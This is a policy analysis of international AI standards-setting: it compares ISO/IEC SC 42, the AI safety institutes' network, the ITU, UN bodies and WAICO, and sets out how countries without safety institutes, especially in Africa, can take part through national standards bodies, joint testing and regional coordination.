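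SC 42 probably has more expertise in AI than Fort's grade suggests. Fort gives the grade because SC 42's members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI, but the committee's experts write the text, and many of them work on AI for a living. SC 42 is more likely to be short of people who test the most advanced models and do not work for the companies that sell them. Safety institutes employ such people, and an institute can advise its national body on how to vote and offer one of its staff for a working group. Fort thinks this would also reduce the risk of capture by industry.

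This remedy reaches only some countries, since roughly ten of SC 42's 49 participating members have an institute. If those ten send better-prepared experts and the other 39 don't, the committee gains expertise overall, but the gap between its members widens. Even in those ten, institute staff know a lot about dangerous capabilities in large models but probably much less about how a welfare office in Lagos uses software.

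The small groups' high grade for expertise also needs some qualification, because the science of testing is immature. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that changing a prompt's wording can significantly change a model's score. They also quote Britain's own institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Thresholds are even less settled. Many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would impose strict rules on models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. The proposed limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Part of this disagreement is technical, but some must be about how much risk to accept. A group of like-minded countries could settle that for itself, as Fort suggests. But it would be relying on shared values, so the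 grade for expertise is weak evidence that anyone else should accept the answer.

### What the institutes' network has done since 2024

Fort hoped that governments would widen the institutes' mandates to include standard-setting, but the institutes have moved towards measurement. When their network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, the UK government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation.

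The American institute has a role in standards, but it also represents the United States. NIST (2026), the agency that houses it, wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, along with high-quality measurement science. This is normal for a government body, but it weakens Fort's argument that the institutes would represent the public interest, because a Kenyan user of an American chatbot is not part of the public that the American institute serves.

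The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is the best evidence of what a small group can produce. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often with another language model as the grader. An evaluator who followed it would:

1. decide why she is testing and define exactly what she wants to measure;
2. survey the available benchmarks and check whether they measure it, how hard they are and whether models may have seen the answers in training;
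3. design a protocol that uses the same scoring rules for every model;
4. try to draw out each model's full abilities, because a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model look weak;
5. run the test, record the results and look for errors.

The guidance also recommends that test conditions resemble real use as closely as practical. An evaluator in Kano could cite this to justify testing a bank's chatbot in Hausa.

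The network's advice doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, although much of it applies to them too. Nor does it cover how to interpret results, so it sets no threshold for what counts as safe. The network has avoided the kind of standard that Fort thought a like-minded group was most suited to setting. This makes its narrow membership less of a problem, because each country can still set its own threshold.

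Fort expected the network to be responsive. It finished the guidance 20 months after its launch in November 2024, and seven months after members reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months, but it is broader and had to pass ballots in dozens of countries.

AI still moved faster than the network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes a shift from models that mainly produce information to systems that carry out tasks with tools, some of which match or exceed human baselines on particular tests. By the time the network finished its guidance on automated model tests, much of the concern had already moved to agents. According to AISI, agents will get particular attention in its next documents. By comparison, an SC 42 project that started now could run until the end of 2029 under the normal time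 limit.

One way to reduce this problem is to separate the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly from those that don't. NAAIMES warns evaluators about "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. A standard that named particular benchmarks could be obsolete before its final ballot, but the advice to check an automated grader against human judgement on a sample of answers should last for years. SC 42 could standardise such methods, while the network kept a list of suitable benchmarks up to date. This differs from Fort's division of labour, in which the small group handles all the measurement standards.

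The circumstances behind Fort's case for the US–China group have also changed. In 2024 she found no formal safety institute in China. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) now co-leads the programme behind the report by Qiao and colleagues, with researchers at Renmin University and Cambridge. Technical talks would therefore have an obvious Chinese participant. Political support looks harder to get. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

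Incident response also probably doesn't belong mainly to the United States and China. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern advanced AI and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Most of the others could use a shared standard. A failure may also show up first in a country that only buys AI, and that country's report would be more useful to other countries in a common format. The two powers might still want a private agreement on emergencies, but SC 42 seems a better place to set the reporting format.

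### Drafting in a small group, then adopting in SC 42

Fort suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42 to have them made international standards. In theory, this would combine the speed and expertise of the small group with the legitimacy of the large one. The Seoul group isn't a member of ISO, so a national body would have to submit the text for it. Five countries would also have to promise experts, which the group's members could easily do among themselves.

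The network's ten members could not adopt the text by themselves. Eight of them have a vote in SC 42 (the EU has none, and Kenya was not a participating member in about 2024). If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 negative votes would stop a draft. Developing countries hold about 16 of the 49 seats, so they could block a text they all opposed.

Starting with a small group may not save time. If the group takes seven to 20 months and SC 42 then takes its full 36, the process lasts 43 to 56 months, longer than starting in SC 42. It can save time if the group's members use their text while SC 42 works on it, or if SC 42 accepts the text as nearly finished and skips the drafting stages. OOXML took the second route and passed about 15 months after Ecma submitted it, but it skipped the stages in which other countries could have questioned its design.

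The main objection is that countries outside the small group would only ratify what others had decided. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made a similar point at a UN Security Council session on AI in September 2026. According to Dunya News, she said that developing countries should not simply receive standards and norms that they had not adequately helped to create. Her country already has a vote as a participating member of SC 42, but voting on a finished text would not give it the role in creating standards that she asked for.

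The history of the network's guidance gives the objection some support. NAAIMES builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated testing. NIST wrote that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of the American institute's efforts. If SC 42 adopted the guidance, some of its main choices would have passed from one country to ten and then to 49, with less room to change them at each step. The United States may simply have had the most complete draft, so this needn't mean that anyone behaved badly. Other members contributed too. The guidance refers readers to a testing kit from Singapore's IMDA, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) credits Australia's institute with a part in the work.

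Some questions that affect poorer countries are still open. NAAIMES, for example, does not settle whether versions of a test that need less computing power count as good practice. If the full version of a test cost $50,000 to run and a reduced one cost $2,000, a later standard that accepted only the full version would shut out most evaluators in Kampala or La Paz, however skilled. The French institute has argued that evaluators with few resources should start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if these find something. This view might well win, but countries that support it would do better to argue for it before the network's members agree on an answer.

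Fort also doesn't discuss a problem with her combined route. She assigns safety thresholds to the Seoul group because its members have similar values and a similar appetite for risk. If SC 42 then adopts those thresholds, they will apply in countries that may share neither. The reason for letting the small group write a threshold is therefore also a reason not to adopt it globally. This objection is much weaker for a measurement method, which can be useful to countries that disagree about risk.

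The objection that other countries only ratify would lose most of its force under these conditions:

- The small group publishes its choice of subject and its early drafts, and answers comments from any country. NIST has already put its own draft guidance out for public comment.
- The text enters SC 42 as a working draft that the experts can rewrite.
- The standard covers the method of testing and leaves the pass mark to each country.
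- Evaluators in countries outside the group get money to try the test before the enquiry vote, and the drafters record what they changed as a result.
- The small group's members adopt SC 42's final version at home, even where it differs from their own.

The last condition matters because, if the British and American institutes kept using their original text, any change that Uganda won in SC 42 would apply mostly to countries like Uganda. It may also be the hardest condition to meet, because the institutes would have to give up control of a document they wrote.

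Meeting these conditions would take time. It would be hard to justify waiting three years to hear from every country before using a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The small group could use such a test immediately, with a fixed expiry date, while SC 42 worked on a replacement. The objection is also weaker while the group applies the test only to its own developers. If American and British institutes find a dangerous model before its release, people in Nigeria benefit without having to follow anyone's standard. Their claim to a say in the test becomes much stronger once Nigerian companies have to pass it.

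A network with legal powers would have to meet an even higher standard. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of institutes could pause development of a model with unacceptable risks. They may be right that somebody needs this power, but the network would be making decisions for countries that don't build such models and still bear some of the risk, or lose some of the benefits if development stops.

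### Forums that claim breadth

Several other forums have more members than the institutes' network, and some have more than SC 42. Only one of them writes technical standards.

| Forum | Membership | Does it write technical standards for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 49 participating national bodies in September 2025 | Yes |
| ITU | 194 states and over 1,000 other organisations | Yes |
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | No, but it publishes guidance on testing |
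| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, one ratification reported by November 2026 | No, but it can align its members' standards |

The ITU has the strongest claim to be a global forum. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) compares the ITU's 194 member states with the 48 participating members that SC 42 had at the time, and concludes that the ITU has the broadest constituency. This comparison favours the ITU because it sets a whole organisation against a single committee, while ISO as a whole has 170 national members. A fairer comparison would count the countries that send experts to the ITU's own groups on AI. The ITU does have a clear advantage for small regulators because it provides most of its standards free.

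Facial recognition is the best-known AI example in complaints that the ITU's procedures are too loose. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It also reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and that African states in particular often lack the resources to write their own.

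This suggests that membership is an unreliable measure of legitimacy. Every African government could have taken part in these ITU discussions, but companies that sell surveillance equipment wrote the proposals, and the people being surveilled probably had little say. The report doesn't establish how many African countries adopted the facial recognition texts, though, since it described ITU standards in general. American and European companies also propose standards that suit their products, as Microsoft did with OOXML, so the ITU's openness to companies is not unusual. The more specific worry is that the ITU's procedures make a weak proposal easier to pass, and that some of the companies best placed to oppose one have left.

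The ITU also works with ISO and IEC on standards for the authenticity of images, sound and video. Such joint work could combine the ITU's links to governments with ISO's stricter balloting, and would spare small countries from following the same subject in two places.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, lets governments and others discuss policy. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks neither body can lead to binding rules, reports no discussion of a UN treaty on AI, and harshly criticizes the UN's record on the subject.

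Still, these bodies could help bring neglected subjects to standards committees. ISO and IEC react to proposals from their members, so a subject that no well-resourced country cares about may never reach SC 42. If the panel found that safety tests routinely fail in African languages, a country would have better evidence for a proposal and could use the Dialogue to find four other countries willing to supply experts. There is enough interest in AI for this. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022.

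### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reports give different numbers of members:

- 29 countries signed on the first day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Barton (2026), in *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO*, gives 30, but the official count is more likely to be right.
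- Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records, which makes 37.
- EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members by 10 November, when China became the first to approve the agreement.

WAICO needs three ratifications to start work, so signatures alone do not make it an operating body.

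SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 countries that had signed on to WAICO by August. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's people, but their populations add up to about 40 percent. WAICO's membership is far broader than that of the institutes' network, and most of its members belong to the Global Majority. But the United States, the EU, Japan, India and Nigeria are not on the list. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the network.

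UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is formally open to every state, and the only condition of membership is the Council's approval. This makes it closer to the WTO's idea of an open standards body than an invitation-only network would be. However, the WTO also looks for recognised activities in standardisation, and WAICO has none yet.

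The agreement lets WAICO "align and coordinate" its members' technical standards, as Magliveras describes. This could mean anything from exchanging information to choosing a single standard for all members. The Council can set up working groups, so WAICO could begin drafting its own standards later.

WAICO's voting rules would let a minority of members make decisions. The Council aims for consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs only two-thirds of the members present and voting, and only two-thirds of all members have to be present. With 29 members, 20 could meet and decide with 14 votes. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.) With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. Poorer members might welcome such gifts because they lower everyone's fees, but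 the gifts could also give companies influence.

China proposed WAICO, hosts it and ratified it first, and has far greater AI capabilities than most other members. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will have a real choice or will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. Barton notes that no major US ally was among the founders, and thinks AI governance could split into separate systems with their own standards. A software company in Nairobi might then have to pass different tests to sell in Shanghai and in London.

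WAICO could also make such a split less likely. Its members could use its working groups to study SC 42's drafts together, share the cost of testing them and agree on comments before each ballot. Many members have too few AI specialists to do this alone, while China has plenty. Members would have to make sure the comments they submitted were their own.

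## How a country without an AI safety institute can take part

A country can join SC 42 without an AI safety institute. In 2024, Fort named Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines as members that had none, and nearly 40 of the committee's 49 participating members probably still lack one.

Rwanda has since moved somewhat closer to having an AI safety institute. On 8 June 2026 its cabinet approved a National AI Agency, the country's first institution dedicated to AI, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). President Paul Kagame appointed three of its senior officials in October, allAfrica also reported. The agency's job is to speed up AI development, adoption, governance and investment, which is different from testing advanced models. It could still advise Rwanda's standards body, but it may be reluctant to support a demanding safety test because it is also supposed to attract AI investment.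 Saudi Arabia and the Philippines are outside the network of AI safety institutes, but this doesn't show whether they now have an institute, since India has one and is outside the network too.

| Route | What the country gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participating membership of SC 42 | A vote, and the right to nominate experts | An official's time for every main ballot |
| University or industry experts in working groups | A hand in the draft | Several hours a week for three or four years |
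| Regional agreement before ballots | More countries behind the same point | A coordinator, and early access to drafts |
| Tests with another country's institute | Evidence and practical experience | Translators and human graders |
| Membership of the institutes' network | Information, and a say in its guidance | Diplomatic effort and technical staff |
| A shared regional institute | Advisers and testers of its own | A share of perhaps $10 million |
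| Liaison organisations and civil society | A voice, and sometimes a hand in the draft | Unpaid or donor-funded time |

### Joining through the national standards body

Nigeria's standards body is a full member of ISO, so it could become a participating member of SC 42 by notifying ISO. It could then vote on new projects as well as finished drafts. Setting up a mirror committee that actually reads the drafts would be harder.

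Most of the people for such a committee already work in government, hospitals, banks and universities. It is normal to rely on existing institutions. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) points out that African countries have computer incident response teams, although the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute when the paper was written. A team member with years of experience handling hacked government systems could probably say a lot about a draft standard on AI incidents.

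Membership mainly takes up the time of the official who runs the committee. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. If each takes three years and goes through three main ballots, a participating member has to respond to about 60 ballots a year. Abstaining on all of them would take about 30 hours, at half an hour each. That workload is manageable, but a country that always abstains gains little from membership.

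Eswatini is trying to build expertise inside its standards body instead of creating a separate institute. On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, which supplies expertise in AI governance, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, according to allAfrica (2026). The centre will start with the authority's own operations and later train standards officers, auditors and regulators. The partners have also proposed a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. Certification would have to wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

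This order seems sensible for a small country, since the same staff could later comment on draft standards. So far, though, the centre's plans cover using ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 but not changing them.

### Finding experts and allies

A country without an AI safety institute will have more trouble finding experts than getting a vote. In an opinion piece carried by allAfrica in June 2026, Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. There were two candidates, and both were booked for the year.

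A working group also needs people with less specialised knowledge. A lawyer, for example, can see that a clause assumes a data protection authority the country doesn't have. National bodies may also be able to get help from specialists who have moved abroad for the higher salaries and better resources that Okolo and Raji describe. A Ghanaian researcher in Toronto could represent Ghana on online calls, although she might know less about how Ghanaian banks use AI today than someone who works in one.

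Companies can also lend experts. The national standards body should then ask who pays each expert, and its mirror committee, not the company, should decide on the country's comments.

Countries can save a lot of work by preparing for ballots together. Only members of SC 42 receive committee drafts, so at least one country in a region has to belong to it. For an eight-week comment period, neighbours could proceed like this:

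1. In the first week, the members of SC 42 tell their neighbours what the draft covers and which clauses look doubtful.
2. Over the next three weeks, each country checks those clauses against its own laws, languages and infrastructure.
3. In the fifth week, they meet online and choose perhaps five points that matter to all of them.
4. Those that belong to SC 42 send in comments in their own names, with evidence from home.

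It helps if each country includes evidence from home in its comments, because a committee may treat identical letters from several countries as one comment, or suspect that a sponsor wrote them. African countries can start from the shared concerns in the African Union's AI strategy, which include bias, unemployment, gender equality and unequal access to AI.

Countries within a region have to reach agreement early, before negotiators finish a text. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana did not become observers on the responsible committee until 2025, after it had finished the text.

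Neighbouring countries may also disagree. If one government wants foreign AI investment and another worries about surveillance, their joint comment could end up too vague to change anything. They would do better to agree on three clauses and vote as they like on the rest.

### Testing in local languages

A national body that votes against a draft has to give technical reasons, and a test is a good way to find some. Suppose Nigeria wants to know whether chatbots help with fraud more readily in Hausa than in English. A university in Kano could take 500 English test questions, pay $4 each to have them translated and checked, and ask five chatbots to answer them. If two Hausa speakers each spend two minutes grading every answer, they will work about 167 hours in total. At $10 an hour, the test would cost less than $4,000, not counting supervision and computing.

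If a chatbot helped with 50 of the Hausa requests but only 10 of the same requests in English, Nigeria could make a specific comment on any standard that tests chatbots only in English and send a specific complaint to the developer.

Another country's safety institute could help design the test and check the grading. In 2025, Singapore's institute led an exercise in which members of the international network, including Kenya, tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automatic grades didn't always match human ones. The languages included Swahili, and also Farsi and Telugu, neither of which is a main language in any of the network's countries. The network can therefore test languages that matter mostly to countries outside it.

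Universities can also do useful work in a country without an institute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. All three found that services which did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. In Argentina, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta. The laboratory reconstructed the system from its published methodology and found contaminated training data and bias in the database.

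Joint testing may not meet a country's needs if the partner institute chooses all the questions. For example, local staff may end up translating prompts about bioweapons when their regulator wanted to know about loan fraud. Joint testing also does little to influence standards unless someone turns the results into comments on a draft standard, so the agreement with the institute should specify who will do this and when.

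### Kenya's place in the institutes' network

Kenya joined the network at its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, when few details of any Kenyan institute were public. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the members as "government bodies", a term that could include a ministry or an envoy's office.

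Membership gives Kenya early information and a say in the network's guidance. According to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, the network began with synthetic content, risk assessment and tests of foundation models. Members also agreed that risk assessments should follow six principles, including transparency and reproducibility. Reproducibility may be the most useful to Kenya, because it could let a university in Nairobi repeat others' tests in Swahili.

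The network has also brought Kenya into regular contact with governments it might want as allies. In September 2026 Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with a group that included Australia and Britain, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Kenya was particularly concerned with protecting children, which President Ruto had also discussed with President Macron of France. Kenya might have had these talks without joining the network, but membership may have helped.

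An envoy can represent a country at meetings but can't judge whether a scoring method works for Swahili. Without technical staff to support its envoy, Kenya would mostly be agreeing to what others had written. Kenya's seat in the international network of AI safety institutes also carries no vote on ISO standards. If Kenya is still not a participating member of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, its cheapest next step is to become one and send the same people to both bodies.

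Other countries can't count on following Kenya, since existing members decide whom to invite. They can, however, ask Kenya to pass on their questions.

### A shared African institute

In August 2025, Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, proposed an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. The other four points are a policy centred on the human rights of the people most at risk, public education about AI, an early warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security. They found that only 26.8 percent of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

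Sharing a safety institute would reduce the cost to each country and make it easier to find staff. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. If that budget is annual, 20 countries could fund an institute with $500,000 each, and all 55 members of the African Union could fund one with about $182,000 each. It would be hard to find a few dozen suitable specialists in most individual African countries, but much easier across the continent.

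A country can build the benchmarks before it has an institute. At the price of the Hausa test above, a first set of 500 translated questions in each of 25 languages would cost about $92,000. Translated questions miss harms that nobody thought of in English, so better benchmarks would cost more.

An African institute would not have a vote in SC 42. It could brief 20 national bodies before a ballot, but each would still have to belong to the committee and submit its own comments. Governments would also have to agree on who hosts the institute, how to share its costs and what its staff may test. What to test could be the hardest to agree on. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear their governments will misuse facial recognition. An institute that depends on governments for its budget may find it harder to test its members' police cameras than to test American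 chatbots.

A smaller version of an AI safety institute already exists outside government in Africa. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (UCT News, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry support it (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). The hub is freer than a government institute to criticise African governments, but it depends on money from two countries that belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. It could supply national bodies with test results and experts fairly soon, whereas a full institute would take years to set up.

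### Liaison organisations and civil society

Uganda and Zimbabwe were two of the five African countries with a vote in SC 42 around 2024. If the committee wrote a standard on facial recognition, Ugandans and Zimbabweans who fear police cameras might not want their national standards bodies to be the only ones representing them.

A continental consumer or digital rights network could speak for them in a working group if it obtained a category A liaison with SC 42, which no African organisation has. It would need somebody who could follow the group for years, which would be hard for a small charity.

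A consumer group can take part more cheaply by asking for a place on its country's mirror committee. It may also be able to comment through another country's public consultation, such as the British one on ISO/IEC 42001. The British committee would then decide what to do with the comment.

In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, Sequera Buzarquis doubts that this kind of participation brings much influence. The article calls civil society's role in AI governance largely symbolic and says that civil society organisations could not join the negotiations at the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi. Those summits were meetings between governments, so they show little about how a working group treats a good comment. But the article also says that few participants in technical standards forums come from outside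 companies.

One of its demands is that developers report the accuracy of facial recognition separately for different groups. This would make a good comment on a draft, and a consumer group could submit it without having a laboratory. Suppose nine in ten faces in a test belong to a group for which the system makes errors 1 percent of the time, and the rest to a group for which it makes errors 11 percent of the time. The overall error rate is 2 percent, which sounds acceptable but hides the much higher rate for the smaller group.

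### A worked example with three experts

Suppose Ghana takes part in SC 42 with a computer scientist from a university, a lawyer from the data protection authority and an engineer from a bank. Each can spare six hours a week for 48 weeks a year, which gives Ghana 864 hours.

If they cover all 61 projects equally, each project gets about 14 hours a year. That is enough to read a draft and point out an obvious mistake, but not to test anything or follow the group's discussions. They could instead spend one hour on each of 59 projects and divide the remaining time between the other two.

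| | All 61 projects equally | Two projects, with a quick look at the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year on each main project | 14 | About 400 |
| Working group calls | Almost none | Most of them |
| Evidence for comments | General knowledge | A test in Twi, and interviews with banks |
| Likely influence | A few obvious corrections | Changes to the substance of one or two standards |

The quick look takes only 7 percent of their time, and it is worth keeping because some serious mistakes are obvious to anyone from the relevant place.

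Ghana should choose projects that matter at home, have just begun and need knowledge that richer members lack. If it picked a method for testing chatbots and a common format for reporting AI incidents, the computer scientist and the engineer would work on the first and the lawyer on the second. Each would read enough of the other project to step in if somebody changed jobs.

For most of the first year, they attend calls and run a small test in Twi. When the committee draft arrives, they limit themselves to 12 comments. In each, they name a clause, explain the problem and offer replacement wording. In the most important one, they say that evaluators must test a chatbot in the languages in which a company sells it, and they include the Twi results.

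Before the deadline, the experts look for countries with the same problem. Rwanda, for example, could add evidence in Kinyarwanda. Allies needn't be poor countries, since people in Wales or the Basque Country might interest the British or Spanish mirror committee in smaller languages. A comment with support from four regions is harder to dismiss as a local concern.

The computer scientist then goes to the meeting that deals with the comments, where Ghana will probably have to compromise. Other members may say that testing every language costs too much. She could propose a test in any language used by more than a tenth of the product's customers, which would keep most of the benefit.

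After a year of useful work, Ghana could offer her as a co-editor. She would have more influence over the wording, and other members would come to her with questions. The job might take 15 hours a week instead of six, so someone would have to pay the university for the extra hours. If Ghana can't find the money, it should give up the second project, because a co-editor who misses deadlines would hurt its reputation more than having no co-editor would.

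The plan is fairly cheap, at about $52,000 in total. This covers about $17,000 a year for the experts' time at $20 an hour, $16,000 for two trips at the Codex fund's average cost, $4,000 for the Twi test and $15,000 for a part-time official. Ghana could still fail to change either standard, for example if large companies opposed the language requirement. But unlike a country that abstained on 61 projects, it would know why it had failed.

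### What institutes and rich countries would have to do

Ghana's plan would work much better with help from countries that already have institutes. The network's evaluation guidance is public, but evaluators also need test questions, example answers and grading instructions. Institutes can't publish all of these, because developers might train their models on the questions. They could share the full set with universities that agree to keep it secret, and publish a smaller practice set. Sharing should go in both directions, and communities should decide the terms on which anyone may use recordings or texts in their languages.

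Funding standing posts would probably do more good than funding extra trips, because Codex found obstacles at home that travel money did not remove. A specialist who costs $50,000 a year could follow a standard for four years for $200,000, the price of about 25 trips. The national body should choose the specialist, and the donor should commit to all four years so that she doesn't have to stop when the committee reaches the enquiry draft.

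Galdon Clavell and Magaard think countries lack AI evaluators mainly because nobody with influence requires evaluations or pays for them. They want the development banks and foundations that fund many AI projects to require independent evaluation as a condition. Eticas has an interest in this, but the argument is plausible. A graduate in Accra is more likely to become an AI tester if there are paying customers, and SC 42 could then draw on more people.

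A funder can commission an audit of an AI system, as the Inter-American Development Bank did for Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will get worse. Robot Laura had processed over 8.6 million patient visits by 2021, when Eticas and the bank published the audit. Eticas also completed an audit of a Latin American child welfare system in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Funding conditions should therefore include a right to publish, so that the people writing standards can see the findings.

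ISO and IEC could also let every full member read working drafts, not only the experts in the working group. A country deciding where to send three people needs to know what the projects are about before the main choices are made. The drawback is that early drafts are often unclear, and some members might object to sentences the editors were about to delete.

### The case for staying out

Some countries might reasonably decide not to take part, because their few experts could do more at home, where badly designed systems are already affecting people. The child welfare system that Eticas audited scored 3.9 million children and, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, in practice detected poverty. In Buenos Aires, police ran facial recognition searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to that list. Civil society organisations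 stopped that system through a court case, without using an international standard.

Governments can also protect people quickly through their contracts. If reviewing a contract takes 80 hours, Ghana's three experts could review ten a year and require suppliers to test their products in local languages. This might prevent more harm than changing one clause of a standard that comes out in 2029.

The two kinds of work can overlap, since the same Twi test could support both a contract and a comment on a draft. A large developer may also refuse to run a special test for Ghana but agree to one that dozens of countries recognise. National work can also fail to change anything. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined had the power to act on what they found, and Amnesty International could not complete its audit of a welfare system in Telangana, India, because it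 didn't get access. International standards could help by specifying what access an auditor needs. Still, a country with only one available expert should probably assign her to contracts and only observe SC 42.

Others object that AI safety work concentrates on risks that matter less to them. Jonathan Shock, who introduced the African hub, said that global work had focused on existential risks and far less on peace and security (TechAfrica News, 2025). Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that safety institutes are set up to study the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

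This is a better reason to stay out of the institutes' network than out of SC 42, which also writes standards for ordinary uses of AI. It also doesn't mean that advanced models matter less to poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues argue that some of these countries could affect whether a global catastrophe happens, for example because they host data centres or supply the human feedback that developers use in training. A catastrophe would also harm countries that had nothing to do with the model. Governments of poorer countries have good reason to care about both fraud in Hausa and dangerous capabilities, though they may want to spend their own money on fraud.

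The hardest objection to answer is that taking part can make a bad standard look more legitimate, which staying away would at least avoid. If Ghana joins SC 42 and loses every argument, ISO can still count it as a participant, and a supplier can tell the Ghanaian regulator that her own country helped write the standard.

But absence has a similar problem, since people may take it for a lack of objections, and the standard can still reach Ghana through trade rules and foreign customers. Ghana can reduce the risk by voting against drafts it opposes, publishing its comments and telling its regulator which ones the committee rejected. It could also decide in advance when to leave. For example, if after two years the committee had rejected all of Ghana's 20 or so technical comments without giving good reasons, Ghana could become an observing member, publicly explain why, and move its three experts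 to work on government contracts.
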